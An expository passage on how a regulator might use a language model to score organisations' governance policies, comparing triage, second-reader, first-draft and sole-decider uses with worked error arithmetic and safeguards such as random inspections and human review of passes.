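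Grading a policy with a model from a different company than the one that wrote it is a simple precaution, but the regulator won't always know which model wrote the policy, and leading models share some mistakes. It is more dependable to give most weight to evidence that the applicant's model couldn't have written, such as system logs, test results and interviews.

### Four uses compared

A regulator can use the same model in very different ways:

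| Use | What an error costs | Who can contest it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases for inspection | A badly governed organisation escapes inspection, or a good one loses time to it | Hardly anyone in the case of a missed organisation | How many badly governed organisations reach the top of the list, checked by random inspections |
| Second reader | Time spent on false alarms | The assessor, before any decision | Share of assessors' errors that the model finds, and the number of false alarms |
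| First draft for an assessor | The model's mistake becomes the official score | The assessor, then the organisation on appeal | A trial of assessors with and without drafts |
| Sole decider | A wrong pass or a wrong refusal | The organisation, but only after the decision | Rates of wrong passes and failures near the pass mark, measured afresh each round |

A regulator can use a model's scores to choose which organisations to inspect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 organisations are badly governed and the regulator can inspect 100. If it chose at random, it would find about 10 of the badly governed ones. If it inspected the 100 with the worst scores and 40 of those were badly governed, it would find four times as many. A model that scored every organisation too high by the same amount would produce the same ranking, so the regulator should check a coefficient that measures agreement on ranking.

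Nobody may ever learn about the 60 organisations that the model missed. The regulator should reserve some inspections, perhaps 20 of the 100, for organisations drawn at random from the rest. In this example, it would then find about five fewer bad organisations each year. After five years, the 100 random inspections would give a rough estimate of how many the model overlooks. They would also discourage companies from writing documents solely to stay off the list.

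When the model serves as a second reader, the assessor scores first, without seeing the model's score, and looks again wherever the two differ. If an assessor wrongly passes 10 of every 100 deficient controls and the model flags seven of those ten, three wrong passes remain. The model will flag fewer if it tends to make the same mistakes as the assessor.

False alarms limit this use. In Bhaladhare's comparison, the model disagreed with a given assessor on an average of at least nine of every 30 controls. Reopening all of them could take more time than the model saves, as the effort of settling disagreements at Sanofi suggests. The regulator could reopen only those where the two scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. An error by the model would then take up some of the assessor's time, but the decision would stay with a person who has already formed a view.

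When the model's score is used as a first draft, the assessor starts from it and can change it. This saves more time than using the model as a second reader, but the accuracy of the final scores depends on how carefully the assessor checks. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of controls and an assessor working alone is wrong on 15%. Using the drafts makes the final scores worse unless the assessor corrects at least a quarter of the model's errors, even if the assessor never changes a correct score to a wrong one.

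A regulator can run a trial to measure how a language model's draft scores affect assessors. It would randomly assign evidence packs to assessors with or without drafts, and a separate panel would decide the correct scores without knowing which packs had drafts. The trial could also test showing assessors the relevant passages without a proposed score, which might keep much of the time saving and reduce the influence of the model's answer.

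If the score decides the outcome without human review, the evidence has to be much stronger. The model would at least have to pass a test for replacing human raters. The regulator would also need to know how often the model errs near the pass mark for each kind and size of organisation it licenses, including organisations that have had time to learn how the model scores.

Appeals correct only wrongful refusals, because an organisation that the model wrongly passes will not complain and the customers at risk won't know about the error. Repeat applications make wrongful passes more likely. An organisation with a true score of 2.5 and a 20% chance of passing a mark of 3 on each attempt has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, if the errors are independent. A human should therefore review a random sample of passes as well as every contested refusal. The regulator should also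 compare each new application with the previous one to check whether the governance has changed or only the wording.
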